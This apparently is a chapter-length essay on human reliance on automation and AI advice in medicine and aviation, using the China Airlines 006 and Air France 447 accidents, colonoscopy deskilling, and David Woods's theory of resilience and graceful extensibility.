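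Other studies have found much less harm. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Overall, the AI made them more accurate. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. The specialists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may be why so few changed a correct one. That explanation would fit Smith et al.'s conclusion about early suggestions, but Rosbach and colleagues did not compare this order with the reverse.

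Kristina Lång and colleagues ran the largest trial, MASAI, in ordinary breast screening in Sweden. They randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans, and one read the rest.

If AI misled radiologists into passing scans with visible tumours, more cancers should come to light between screenings. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain this small difference, but the researchers had set out to show that AI screening was not appreciably worse, and it met their standard.

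The results of the Swedish trial and the mammography experiment are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately included many wrong suggestions in their experiment, while any errors in the Swedish trial were the AI's own, made on ordinary scans, most of which show no cancer. Some Swedish radiologists may well have missed a tumour because the AI gave the scan a low score. If so, the AI helped them find enough other tumours to offset those misses. The trial is the better guide to whether a screening service should adopt that AI, but the experiment gives a better idea of what would happen if the AI got worse, for example after a hospital bought a new type of scanner.

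### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation should let people see when the machine's reasoning is bad. The nurses' results are discouraging because the annotations were meant to do this, yet participants who had them still did worse when the AI was most misleading.

A test with practising clinicians had a similar result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with an explanation, in the form of an X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the AI, accuracy fell by 9.1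 points instead. The difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance.

People can overlook contrary evidence even when it is in front of them. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which student volunteers did simulated cockpit tasks with a computer that sometimes gave false prompts. The students made errors on about 65% of the false prompts, although the flight instruments contradicted the computer. An explanation would put more information on the screen, but these students already had enough to know that the prompts were wrong.

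Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, an explanation that highlighted the AI's path made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a marked path takes much less effort than solving the maze. A highlighted X-ray doesn't offer the same shortcut, because the doctor can see where the AI found its evidence but still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia.

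Showing people how confident an AI is doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether somebody's income was above a certain level. When the AI displayed its confidence, people relied on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But their decisions were no more accurate overall. The researchers suggested that, to improve accuracy, people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. Ignoring the AI when its confidence is low helps only if the person can do better on that case.

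A score also has to reflect how likely the AI is to be wrong. The flight-planning software would probably have given its eastern route a high score, because it treated the forecast as certain and the route avoided all the bad weather in the forecast. A score that included the uncertainty of the weather would have warned the pilots, but software that could calculate such a score could also have used it to choose a better route.

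In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose where to divert a flight. They compared an AI that recommended airports with one that gave continuous support by helping pilots keep track of relevant information during the flight. With continuous support, pilots could reason forward from the situation to a decision instead of backward from the computer's answer, although this did not always last. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of help. A pilot who already knows the weather at the nearby airports is better placed to notice that the recommended one is a poor choice.

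## Can a supervisor take over when the automation gives up?

A pilot who rejects a computer's route still has an autopilot to fly the aircraft. Taking over from the autopilot is harder, because the pilot has to control the aircraft while working out what has gone wrong and, as Bainbridge warned, may be out of practice. The handover can also come late, after the automation has been masking the problem for some time.

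Suppose a ventilator automatically adjusts a patient's oxygen supply to keep the level in the blood at 94%. The patient's lungs begin to fail, and the machine raises the share of oxygen in the air it delivers from 30% to 50%, and then to 80%. The bedside monitor still reads 94%, so the patient looks stable to a passing nurse. Once the machine is delivering pure oxygen, it can't compensate any further. The reading drops, an alarm sounds, and the nurse takes charge of a patient who is much sicker than an hour ago and has no reserve left. Resilience researchers call this pattern decompensation. The nurse could have noticed the decline earlier by checking how much oxygen the ventilator was delivering, but nurses usually check the blood oxygen reading, which stayed at 94% until the ventilator reached its limit.

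### China Airlines flight 006

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes the same sequence in an aircraft. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The engine went out a minute and a half later. The stronger thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

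A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, the vertical control surface on the tail. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel left, which it could do only up to about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | Banked 2° left, about 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | Banked 3° left, 243 knots |
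| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Still banked about 3° left, slowing |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Wings level, rolling slowly right |
| 10:14:33 | At the limit | Banked 23° right, 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | Banked 64° right, nose dropping |

The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. Within a few seconds the wheel returned to the centre, removing the correction that had been holding back the roll. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The attitude indicators, which show how the aircraft is tilted, swung to positions the pilots could not believe, and they concluded that the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. Parts of the tail had broken off and two people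 had serious injuries, but he landed safely at San Francisco.

According to the NTSB, the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That is a fair description of events up to 10:13:58. Until then, the heading had changed by only about four degrees and the wings looked level. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the angle of the control wheel, which the captain did not regularly check. But for the next 52 seconds, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right. The captain missed it because he was concentrating almost entirely on the airspeed indicator directly beside it.

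The crew also had enough time to avoid the accident. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it lower down without incident. Boeing's training manual told pilots to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred before disconnecting the autopilot, and to hold the controls firmly as they disconnected it. Following this procedure in time would have given the captain an aircraft that was nearly in balance.

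It was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei, where the flight had started. The NTSB found no evidence that fatigue had impaired the captain, partly because he had been alert to the engine problem. That reasoning isn't very convincing, since a tired pilot might well concentrate on one problem and stop checking for others.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left for a rest at about 2:02, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months later.

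At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measured speeds disagreed, the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacked the usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

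At this point the aircraft was still close to level flight. Alternate law would have kept it nearly level without the pilot pulling or pushing the stick, and he mainly had to make small corrections to keep the wings level. But the engines were producing slightly too little thrust to hold speed, because the crew had just slowed for turbulence. The co-pilot at the controls made large movements to stop the aircraft rolling while pulling the nose up to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed rapidly. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued.

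The left speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. The stall warning began at 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and sounded for 54 seconds. The co-pilot who was flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again, although only lowering it could have prevented the stall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. By the time the captain returned, at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

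The cockpit displays made the situation hard to diagnose. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the messages showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" within 11 seconds, yet neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have made that warning harder to notice.

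The flight director, a pair of bars that show where to point the nose, may also have encouraged the pilot to pull up. It disappeared and then came back by itself. When the stall warning began, the flight director was set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so a pilot who followed it would have raised the nose.

The stall warning then became misleading. At measured speeds below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again.

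Neither co-pilot had ever practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises early in their careers, at low altitude, when they were expecting the warning. A few months before the accident, they had a simulator session on unreliable airspeed, but it included none of the messages that filled the screen that night.

Regulators had classed a loss of airspeed as "major", the same grade Boeing later gave an unintended activation of MCAS. They assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. The BEA pointed out that these two safeguards can fail together, because a crew that cannot steady the aircraft is unlikely to diagnose the problem. European test pilots later tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating, but this is weak reassurance because test pilots evaluating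 a blocked probe presumably know that it is blocked.

### What the Air France accident supports

The BEA's evidence only partly supports the common account of Flight 447, in which the pilots' skills had decayed because the autopilot did the flying. The BEA's report faults the co-pilots' manual handling and cites an internal Air France review that had found some long-haul pilots' flying skills to be poor. But the co-pilots could not have lost the skill of hand-flying at high altitude if nobody had taught it to them.

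The accident also differs from the ventilator example and China Airlines 006 because the Air France autopilot had not been hiding a growing fault, and it disconnected while the aircraft was still flying normally. The case therefore supports a different claim, that a trained crew can fail to cope with a sudden handover even when the aircraft is in a good state. The crew would very probably have survived if they had held the nose and thrust steady for a minute.

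It is less clear how many other crews would have done the same. Other aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before without straying seriously from their flight paths. The BEA thought other crews might well ignore the first brief stall warnings, as this crew did, because pilots in earlier incidents had also taken such warnings to be false, but it did not say they might well repeat the climb.

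The recorders also do not show why the pilot kept pulling up. The BEA considers it possible that he was following the flight director, feared that the aircraft was going too fast, or half-remembered a nose angle that the stall procedure gives for take-off. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so we cannot tell from the accident alone which change would have helped most.

### Which flying skills fade

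In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings in a simulator with different amounts of automation. All 16 had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

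The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, 11 times when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 times when flying by hand without it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The pilots had more trouble after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens quickly. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

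The pilots did worse when they had to do the thinking that the flight computer normally does. All but one could still tune a radio beacon, although none had been practising. But they strayed from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large suggest that the pilots had forgotten or misunderstood the assignment, since clumsy flying would usually cause smaller ones. Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures and introduced three failures, one of which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. They found that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognising failures than with handling the aircraft.

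About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. How much a pilot's mind wandered during automated flight was related to how well they did on the thinking tasks. Perhaps following what the computer is doing helps pilots keep their skills, or perhaps more capable pilots are better at paying attention.

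The study can't show that automation weakened these pilots' skills, because nobody had tested the pilots before they began using it. An experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971 provides some of the missing evidence. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their manual skills if they had learned them well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

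The results suggest that a pilot may still fly smoothly by hand after years with an autopilot, yet have trouble working out what has failed. None of this directly tests the situation on flight 447. The 747 pilots knew that researchers were grading them, and nobody suddenly handed them control at 35,000 feet at night.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a similar effect in doctors. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

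The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it lowered the detection rate by about a fifth. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The AI days were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to come before or after the AI was introduced, so the two groups differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower for the later patients. They could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for more than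 a third of patients. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

The fall may also matter less to patients than it seems. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they don't suggest that the doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

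"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if the AI did cause the drop. These doctors had practised for nearly 28 years on average, and it would be odd for such an established skill to fade in three months. They were also still using it, since 648 of the 1,382 examinations analysed from after the AI arrived were unaided. A change of habit seems more likely. A doctor who has grown used to a marker appearing over each growth may search less actively, even on days when no marker will appear. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on "endoscopist behaviour".

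A stronger study would introduce the AI at different clinics in a random order and compare their doctors' unaided results in the same months. Seasonal changes and shifts in referral patterns would then affect clinics with and without the AI alike. The study could also record where the doctors look, to distinguish a lost skill from a less careful search.

### Manual practice

Practice should concentrate on the skills that fade. A pilot who switches off the autopilot for the last few minutes of a flight but leaves the route in the computer practises steering, a skill pilots retain fairly well without much practice. According to both studies of pilots, navigating without the computer and diagnosing a failed instrument need practice more often.

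After the accident, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed that included flying in alternate law at high altitude and responding to a stall warning. The BEA also wanted instructors to surprise crews in training, because crews usually knew which failure was coming. Both measures are sensible responses to the accident, but the BEA's report has no data on how well they work.

The cost is mostly simulator time, which airlines are reluctant to buy. Woods and Sarter found strong economic pressure to shorten pilots' training. When training methods improved, airlines tended to shorten the training rather than raise the standard, much as the law of stretched systems would predict.

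In a clinic, unaided practice can leave some patients worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic did one examination in five unaided to keep its doctors in practice, about 16 of every 1,000 patients would go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. This practice might not preserve the doctors' skill either, since the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations unaided and their detection rate still fell.

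### Gradual transfer of control

A person who moves from watching a system to controlling it needs time to find out what state it is in. The NTSB cites research on pilots who face this problem, and it must be at least as true of the remote operators of driverless cars. Woods and Sarter list a "late or bumpy" transfer of control among the circumstances that can turn a misunderstanding between crew and automation into an accident.

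Boeing's procedure for a failed engine is a simple form of gradual transfer, since the pilot takes over the rudder before everything else. The NTSB thought the captain of flight 006 should have disconnected the autopilot as soon as the engine faltered, because he would then have felt how much correction the aircraft needed. That would have left him less attention for the engine, but he had a first officer and a flight engineer to deal with it.

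Designers can also have the automation shut off some functions and keep others, as alternate law does on the A330. On flight 447, alternate law continued to hold the aircraft's path but removed the protection against stalling. It has several versions with different protections, and the displays did not clearly show the crew which one they were in. The BEA thought the co-pilot may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Every intermediate stage of a handover is another mode for pilots to learn, and it can confuse them just as the modes in the flight computer can.

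### Early warning

The flight recorder from China Airlines 006 shows that the autopilot reached its limit 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An alarm set to sound at half that limit would have warned him an estimated 100 seconds or more before he disconnected the autopilot, while the wings were still nearly level.

An alarm like that would also sound in some harmless situations, such as when turbulence briefly made the autopilot work hard. Some Airbus crews had already learned from brief stall warnings in turbulence that the warning could be false. Setting the threshold low gives the crew more time but makes each alarm less believable, as in Woods and Sorkin's model of alarms.

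A gauge showing how much of its available control the autopilot was using would avoid false alarms, but someone would have to look at it. The 747 already had something close to such a gauge, since the captain's control wheel was turned 23 degrees to the left in front of him.

Early warning is of little use when a failure is sudden. The Air France crew's airspeed readings collapsed within seconds, so no alarm could have given them much notice. But the computers had already detected that the speeds disagreed, and could have displayed a clear message saying so. The BEA recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such disagreements. On flight 447, it could have appeared about 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

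## What is resilience, and how do systems run out of it?

An early warning is useful only if people still have the time, staff and equipment to act on it. Much of Woods's work on resilience is about where that spare capacity comes from and how people lose it without noticing.

The word "resilience" has become so popular that people use it for several different things, which Woods (2015) sorted into four concepts. Suppose a storm cuts off a hospital's electricity:

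- **Rebound** is recovery from damage and a return to normal. The power comes back, and the operating theatres reopen two days later.
- **Robustness** is the ability to absorb a disturbance and carry on as before. Backup generators start within seconds and have fuel for three days.
- **Graceful extensibility** is the ability to stretch when a surprise presses on a system's limits. Floodwater reaches the generators in the basement, so nurses squeeze air into patients' lungs by hand while managers borrow a generator from a builder and look for beds in other hospitals.
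- **Sustained adaptability** is the ability to keep adapting for years as conditions change. A decade later, with different staff and equipment, the hospital can still cope with a new kind of emergency.

Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, presents all four concepts as outcomes that the armed forces want from their systems. But Woods thinks the first two are not enough, and he often uses "resilience" to mean the third.

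Rebound describes how a hospital recovered after a storm, but explaining why one hospital took two days and another took two months requires knowing what each was able to do before the storm arrived. A return to normal can also restore the original weakness, as when a hospital repairs its generators and puts them back in the basement. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) argues that resilience is a set of capabilities for future action, though people often treat it as a state to achieve. Hollnagel divides these capabilities into four potentials: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

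Robustness protects a system against the disturbances its designers anticipated. The autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 compensated for uneven thrust until it had turned the control wheel about 23 degrees, its limit. In 2000, Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued that systems tuned to withstand expected disturbances can be fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in their own design.

Woods adds in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that an event beyond a system's limits is one that does not fit people's picture of how the system works, not simply an improbable one. If a hospital's lifts stopped every time the laundry started up, the failure would be frequent but would still surprise an electrician whose drawings showed no connection between the two.

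This is a good reason not to rely on robustness alone, but it doesn't determine how the hospital should spend its money. A flood wall would make it less likely that anyone had to improvise, and it might save more lives than training staff for the unexpected. The line between robustness and resilience also moves. Borrowing the builder's generator was improvised, but it becomes part of the hospital's plan if the hospital signs a contract to borrow it in future.

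### The theory of graceful extensibility

In 2018 Woods set out a theory based on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change continues. According to the blog post *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), these assumptions sound banal, since nobody believes resources are infinite, but designers fail to take them into account remarkably often.

Woods uses these assumptions to derive ten "proto-theorems" about what he calls units of adaptive behaviour. A unit can be anything that adjusts to events, from a single nurse to a whole hospital. Its capacity for manoeuvre is the range of responses it still has available. Saturation is the point at which it has none left, as when a remote operator responsible for ten driverless cars is busy with one and two more get stuck. The proto-theorems are paraphrased below.

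On managing the risk of saturation:

1. Every unit has a limited capacity to adapt, and nobody knows exactly where the limit lies.
2. Some events will fall outside that limit, so surprises will keep coming.
3. Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its capacity when demand threatens to exhaust it.

On networks of units:

4. No unit can manage this risk alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighbouring units can enlarge or shrink one another's capacity.
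6. As its neighbours pursue their own goals, a unit comes under different pressures and changes how it trades one goal against another.

On outmanoeuvring constraints:

7. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, so it needs two kinds of capacity, and investing in one takes resources from the other.
8. Every unit sees and acts from a particular place in the network, and no place is best for everything.
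9. Any point of view reveals some things and hides others, and people can overcome this only by comparing several.
10. A unit's picture of its own capacity, and of its neighbours', is normally somewhat wrong, and correcting it takes continual effort.

The fifth is easy to see in a hospital. An emergency department that is running out of space gains some if the wards upstairs collect their patients an hour early, and loses some if the hospital across town starts turning ambulances away, even though its own staff may have done nothing differently.

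The seventh explains why organisations get rid of reserves that they later need. On a quiet day, a hospital manager tries to care for the same patients with fewer staff, so an idle nurse looks like waste. After a train crash, the manager tries to care for as many patients as possible with the staff available, and that nurse is the reserve. Most days are more like the quiet one, so an organisation that measures its efficiency every month will tend to cut its reserves to become more efficient.

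Some companies that run large internet services were already making the kind of effort the tenth calls for before Woods published the theory. According to Woods, they expect events to keep testing their limits however well they plan, so they embrace small failures, even during important periods, to learn which skills and tools help. Engineers may deliberately introduce a fault into a working service to see what happens. They then review what happened without blaming anyone, although they expect the next failure to be quite different.

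The cautious name "proto-theorem" suits the theory, because its deduction has a gap near the start. Finite resources and continuing change don't by themselves imply that events will exceed the resources. A bridge built for 40 tonnes may carry different lorries every year, but if none weighs more than 20 tonnes, the bridge will never reach its limit. Woods must also assume either that some changes will be very large or that people will use up any margin they are given. His law of stretched systems would supply the second assumption, but only for organisations under pressure to use their margins.

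### Decompensation and the timing of help

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three ways a system can run out of adaptive capacity or misuse it. The first is decompensation, as when a ventilator hid a patient's decline until it had no more oxygen to add. It can also happen to an organisation that responds too slowly to keep up with events.

Suppose a ward has 20 beds, 18 of them filled. One patient arrives every hour, and nobody leaves. The ward can open one extra bed every two hours by calling in staff and moving equipment. It can start at once or wait until it is full.

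| Hour | Patients | Beds if the ward starts at once | Beds if it starts when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 20 (1 waiting) |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 21 (1 waiting) |
| 5 | 23 | 22 (1 waiting) | 21 (2 waiting) |
| 6 | 24 | 23 (1 waiting) | 22 (2 waiting) |

If the ward starts at once, everyone has a bed through hour four, and one patient is waiting at hour six. If it starts only when full, it fills after two hours, and two patients are waiting at hour six. The ward is 90% full at the beginning in both cases, so staff can't see the danger from occupancy alone.

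Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with the capacity that current and coming events will need. Suppose a ward has two free beds and six patients will arrive in the next six hours. If the ward starts opening more beds now, it can add three and will be one short. If it waits until it is full, it can add only two and will be two short.

Starting early delays the first wait by two hours, from hour three to hour five, and the manager can use that time to get help from other wards or hospitals. It doesn't prevent waits altogether, because patients are arriving twice as fast as the ward can open beds. If the arrivals had stopped after two hours, the ward would have called in staff to open a bed that nobody needed. A manager who regularly starts early will often seem to be wasting money.

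Fire commanders face the same choice with less time. Extra crews take minutes to arrive, and the fire may grow faster than that, so a commander who waits until the need is certain will call too late. Commanders therefore call for help before they are sure they need it and keep some crews in reserve. They try to avoid an "all hands" situation, in which every crew at the scene is busy and none can respond if a floor collapses.

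Hospitals often can't keep a reserve like this. Richard Cook's 2006 study *Being Bumpable* looked at intensive care, where beds are so scarce that units are often full or nearly full. When a new patient needs a bed, the staff may have to "bump" another patient out of the unit. That patient may not have fully recovered, so the staff have to weigh the risk to one person against the risk to the other. Besides treating everyone, they have to keep track of who could safely leave.

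A full unit with two patients who could safely move out therefore has more capacity for manoeuvre than a full unit with none. A hospital dashboard would show both as 100% occupied. Few people besides the doctors and nurses on duty would know the difference, so a manager who wanted to know how close the unit was to its limit would have to ask them.

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when a whole hospital loses its slack. Most health care used to be loosely coupled, so events in one part had little effect on the others. Once every unit runs full, an operation may have to wait because a patient three floors away has no transport home. The title comes from nuclear power, where a vessel "goes solid" when it fills completely with water and has no cushion of steam left. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water flow because they feared this would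 happen.

It is hard for hospitals to act sooner, as the worked example might suggest they should, when nobody knows how many patients will arrive. *Strategies for adapting under pressure*, an interview study with intensive-care staff, distinguishes strategies prepared in advance from those used on the day. Staff mostly used on-the-day strategies because demand was so unpredictable. They moved colleagues between tasks, decided which patients and jobs came first, and communicated more. The main pressure they described was a shortage of staff with the right skills, which a ward can't fix in an afternoon even if it knows exactly how many patients to expect.

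### Working at cross-purposes and persisting with outdated behaviour

The second pattern is working at cross-purposes, in which each group does what makes sense for its own job but together they make things worse. At a fire, crews who attack from opposite sides can drive heat and smoke towards each other, or one crew's hoses can make another's escape route unusable.

*Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, examines such collisions in a hospital. Suppose a ward with one free bed delays accepting a patient from the emergency department, because its nurses are already stretched and may need the bed for a patient who gets worse overnight. The emergency department has to keep the patient, which leaves it less room for arrivals. The ward has protected its own reserve by reducing the emergency department's, as the fifth proto-theorem would suggest.

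In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods cites the February 2021 collapse of the Texas energy supply as a case of brittleness. The collapse had a similar element. Grid operators ordered power cuts to keep the whole network from failing, but some of the cuts hit facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which further reduced the supply of electricity.

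Software agents could conflict in this way too. One might add servers to clear a backlog while another removes them to save money, with each following its instructions correctly. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) asks how to design agents that work well with others during disruptions.

In the third pattern, people keep doing what used to work even though conditions have changed. Woods's main example is how NASA's managers treated foam strikes before the Columbia accident. Evidence against the old approach may accumulate for years, but each piece is small enough to dismiss.

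For each pattern, Woods names a skill that offsets it. Anticipation protects against decompensation, synchronising different roles protects against working at cross-purposes, and learning before a failure makes it unavoidable protects against outdated behaviour. The patterns overlap in practice. NASA's managers held an outdated view of the foam and were also pursuing a schedule that worked against the engineers' concern for safety. An investigator can use the patterns as a list of questions, but would find it difficult to count how many accidents belong to each.

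### The STELLA report

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on three disturbances that threatened to stop online services. In March 2017 about 20 people, including engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange operator IEX, met in New York with researchers from Ohio State University. Each company presented one case, and the others questioned its engineers. The report is named after the snowstorm that then kept many of them from going home.

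In the first case, the automatic setup instructions for a single test server included installing the newest version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages. The instructions applied to every server by default, so an update tool that ran every ten minutes began installing the new version on several hundred machines, where Apache then failed to start. Engineers noticed quickly and restarted Apache, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. Meanwhile, they lost monitoring tools that also depended on Apache, and they had to judge how many more machines they could lose while looking for the cause.

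In the second, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test their software stopped responding. The engineers deleted stalled machines and restarted the service, which seemed to fix it. When a second alert came, they repeated these steps with only partial success. They eventually traced the trouble to a message queue run by an outside supplier, although the console showed it as healthy and the supplier assured them it was not at fault. They moved to a new queue. They would normally have used the broken service to make that change, but they had another method ready.

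The third incident began with a server so slow that even simple commands took minutes. A program that processed its logs had stalled, and the backlog had spread to the server itself. The backlog did more harm because the server also ran a program that recorded every command an engineer typed, partly for use in reviews after incidents. Each command hung until the attempt to record it timed out, which slowed the engineers' response.

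In all the cases, technical reserves such as queues, spare machines and backup systems absorbed the disturbance until it exhausted them. People also acted to limit the consequences, sometimes before those reserves had run out. In some cases, colleagues who weren't involved made themselves available in case something else broke, as a fire commander keeps a crew in reserve. Others kept away from the responders' desks because asking for updates would have distracted them.

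The blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes such work as graceful extensibility. When a failure is completely new, people have to work out on the spot how to change the system so that it functions in conditions nobody designed it for. The engineers in all three cases did this, but luck and foresight also helped. The first company's site stayed up partly because the update process on a few servers happened to be broken too, so those servers kept running the old version of Apache. The second company's engineers were able to move the queue because somebody had prepared another way to do it.

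The companies also chose their own cases, and all three had ended well. They could as easily have filled the two-day workshop with disturbances that engineers had made worse. SNAFUcatchers claim that without continuous effort by engineers, many such services would stop working within days, most within weeks and all within a year. The three cases don't establish this bold prediction, but a company could test it on a copy of its service.

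They are more convincing about how organisations judge sacrifices. Each team had to give up one goal to protect another. A firm might decide not to open for business one morning because it can't confirm that its systems are in the right state. If that decision prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, and the lost business looks like the result of excessive caution. The ward manager who opened a bed that nobody used looks too cautious for the same reason, and both may wait longer before acting next time.

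### Does the theory predict anything?

Some of the proto-theorems would be hard to contradict with any observation, because it is difficult to imagine a hospital with unlimited capacity or a manager who can see everything. Other parts of the theory seem to fit opposite outcomes. Woods holds that systems are more brittle than the people in charge of them realise, but fail less often than that brittleness would suggest because workers adapt to make up the shortfall. A collapse can then be explained by brittleness, and the lack of one by adaptation. To test this, a researcher would need to measure brittleness and adaptation separately, before knowing the outcome.

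Woods describes graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, and his more practical definition of brittleness is "insufficient graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation". These definitions are circular until someone can measure how much capacity a system has left.

Intensive-care planners can already get numerical predictions from a different kind of theory. *A Model of ICU Bumping* uses a Markov chain, which moves randomly between states with fixed probabilities, to predict how often a unit will have to bump patients. Suppose patients arrive at random and would fill 18 beds on average if there were always room. A simpler model of this sort predicts that about 11% of arrivals will find a 20-bed unit full, in which case somebody will have to leave. With 22 beds, the figure falls to between 6% and 7%.

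A planner can check those figures against the unit's records, and they would be more useful than the ten proto-theorems for deciding how many beds to buy. But they hold only while arrivals follow the usual pattern and every bed has a nurse. If half the nurses catch the same virus, the model will still predict 11%. Woods's theory is meant for situations like that. A planner can learn from it that the unit needs some way to extend its capacity, but not how much extra capacity it needs.

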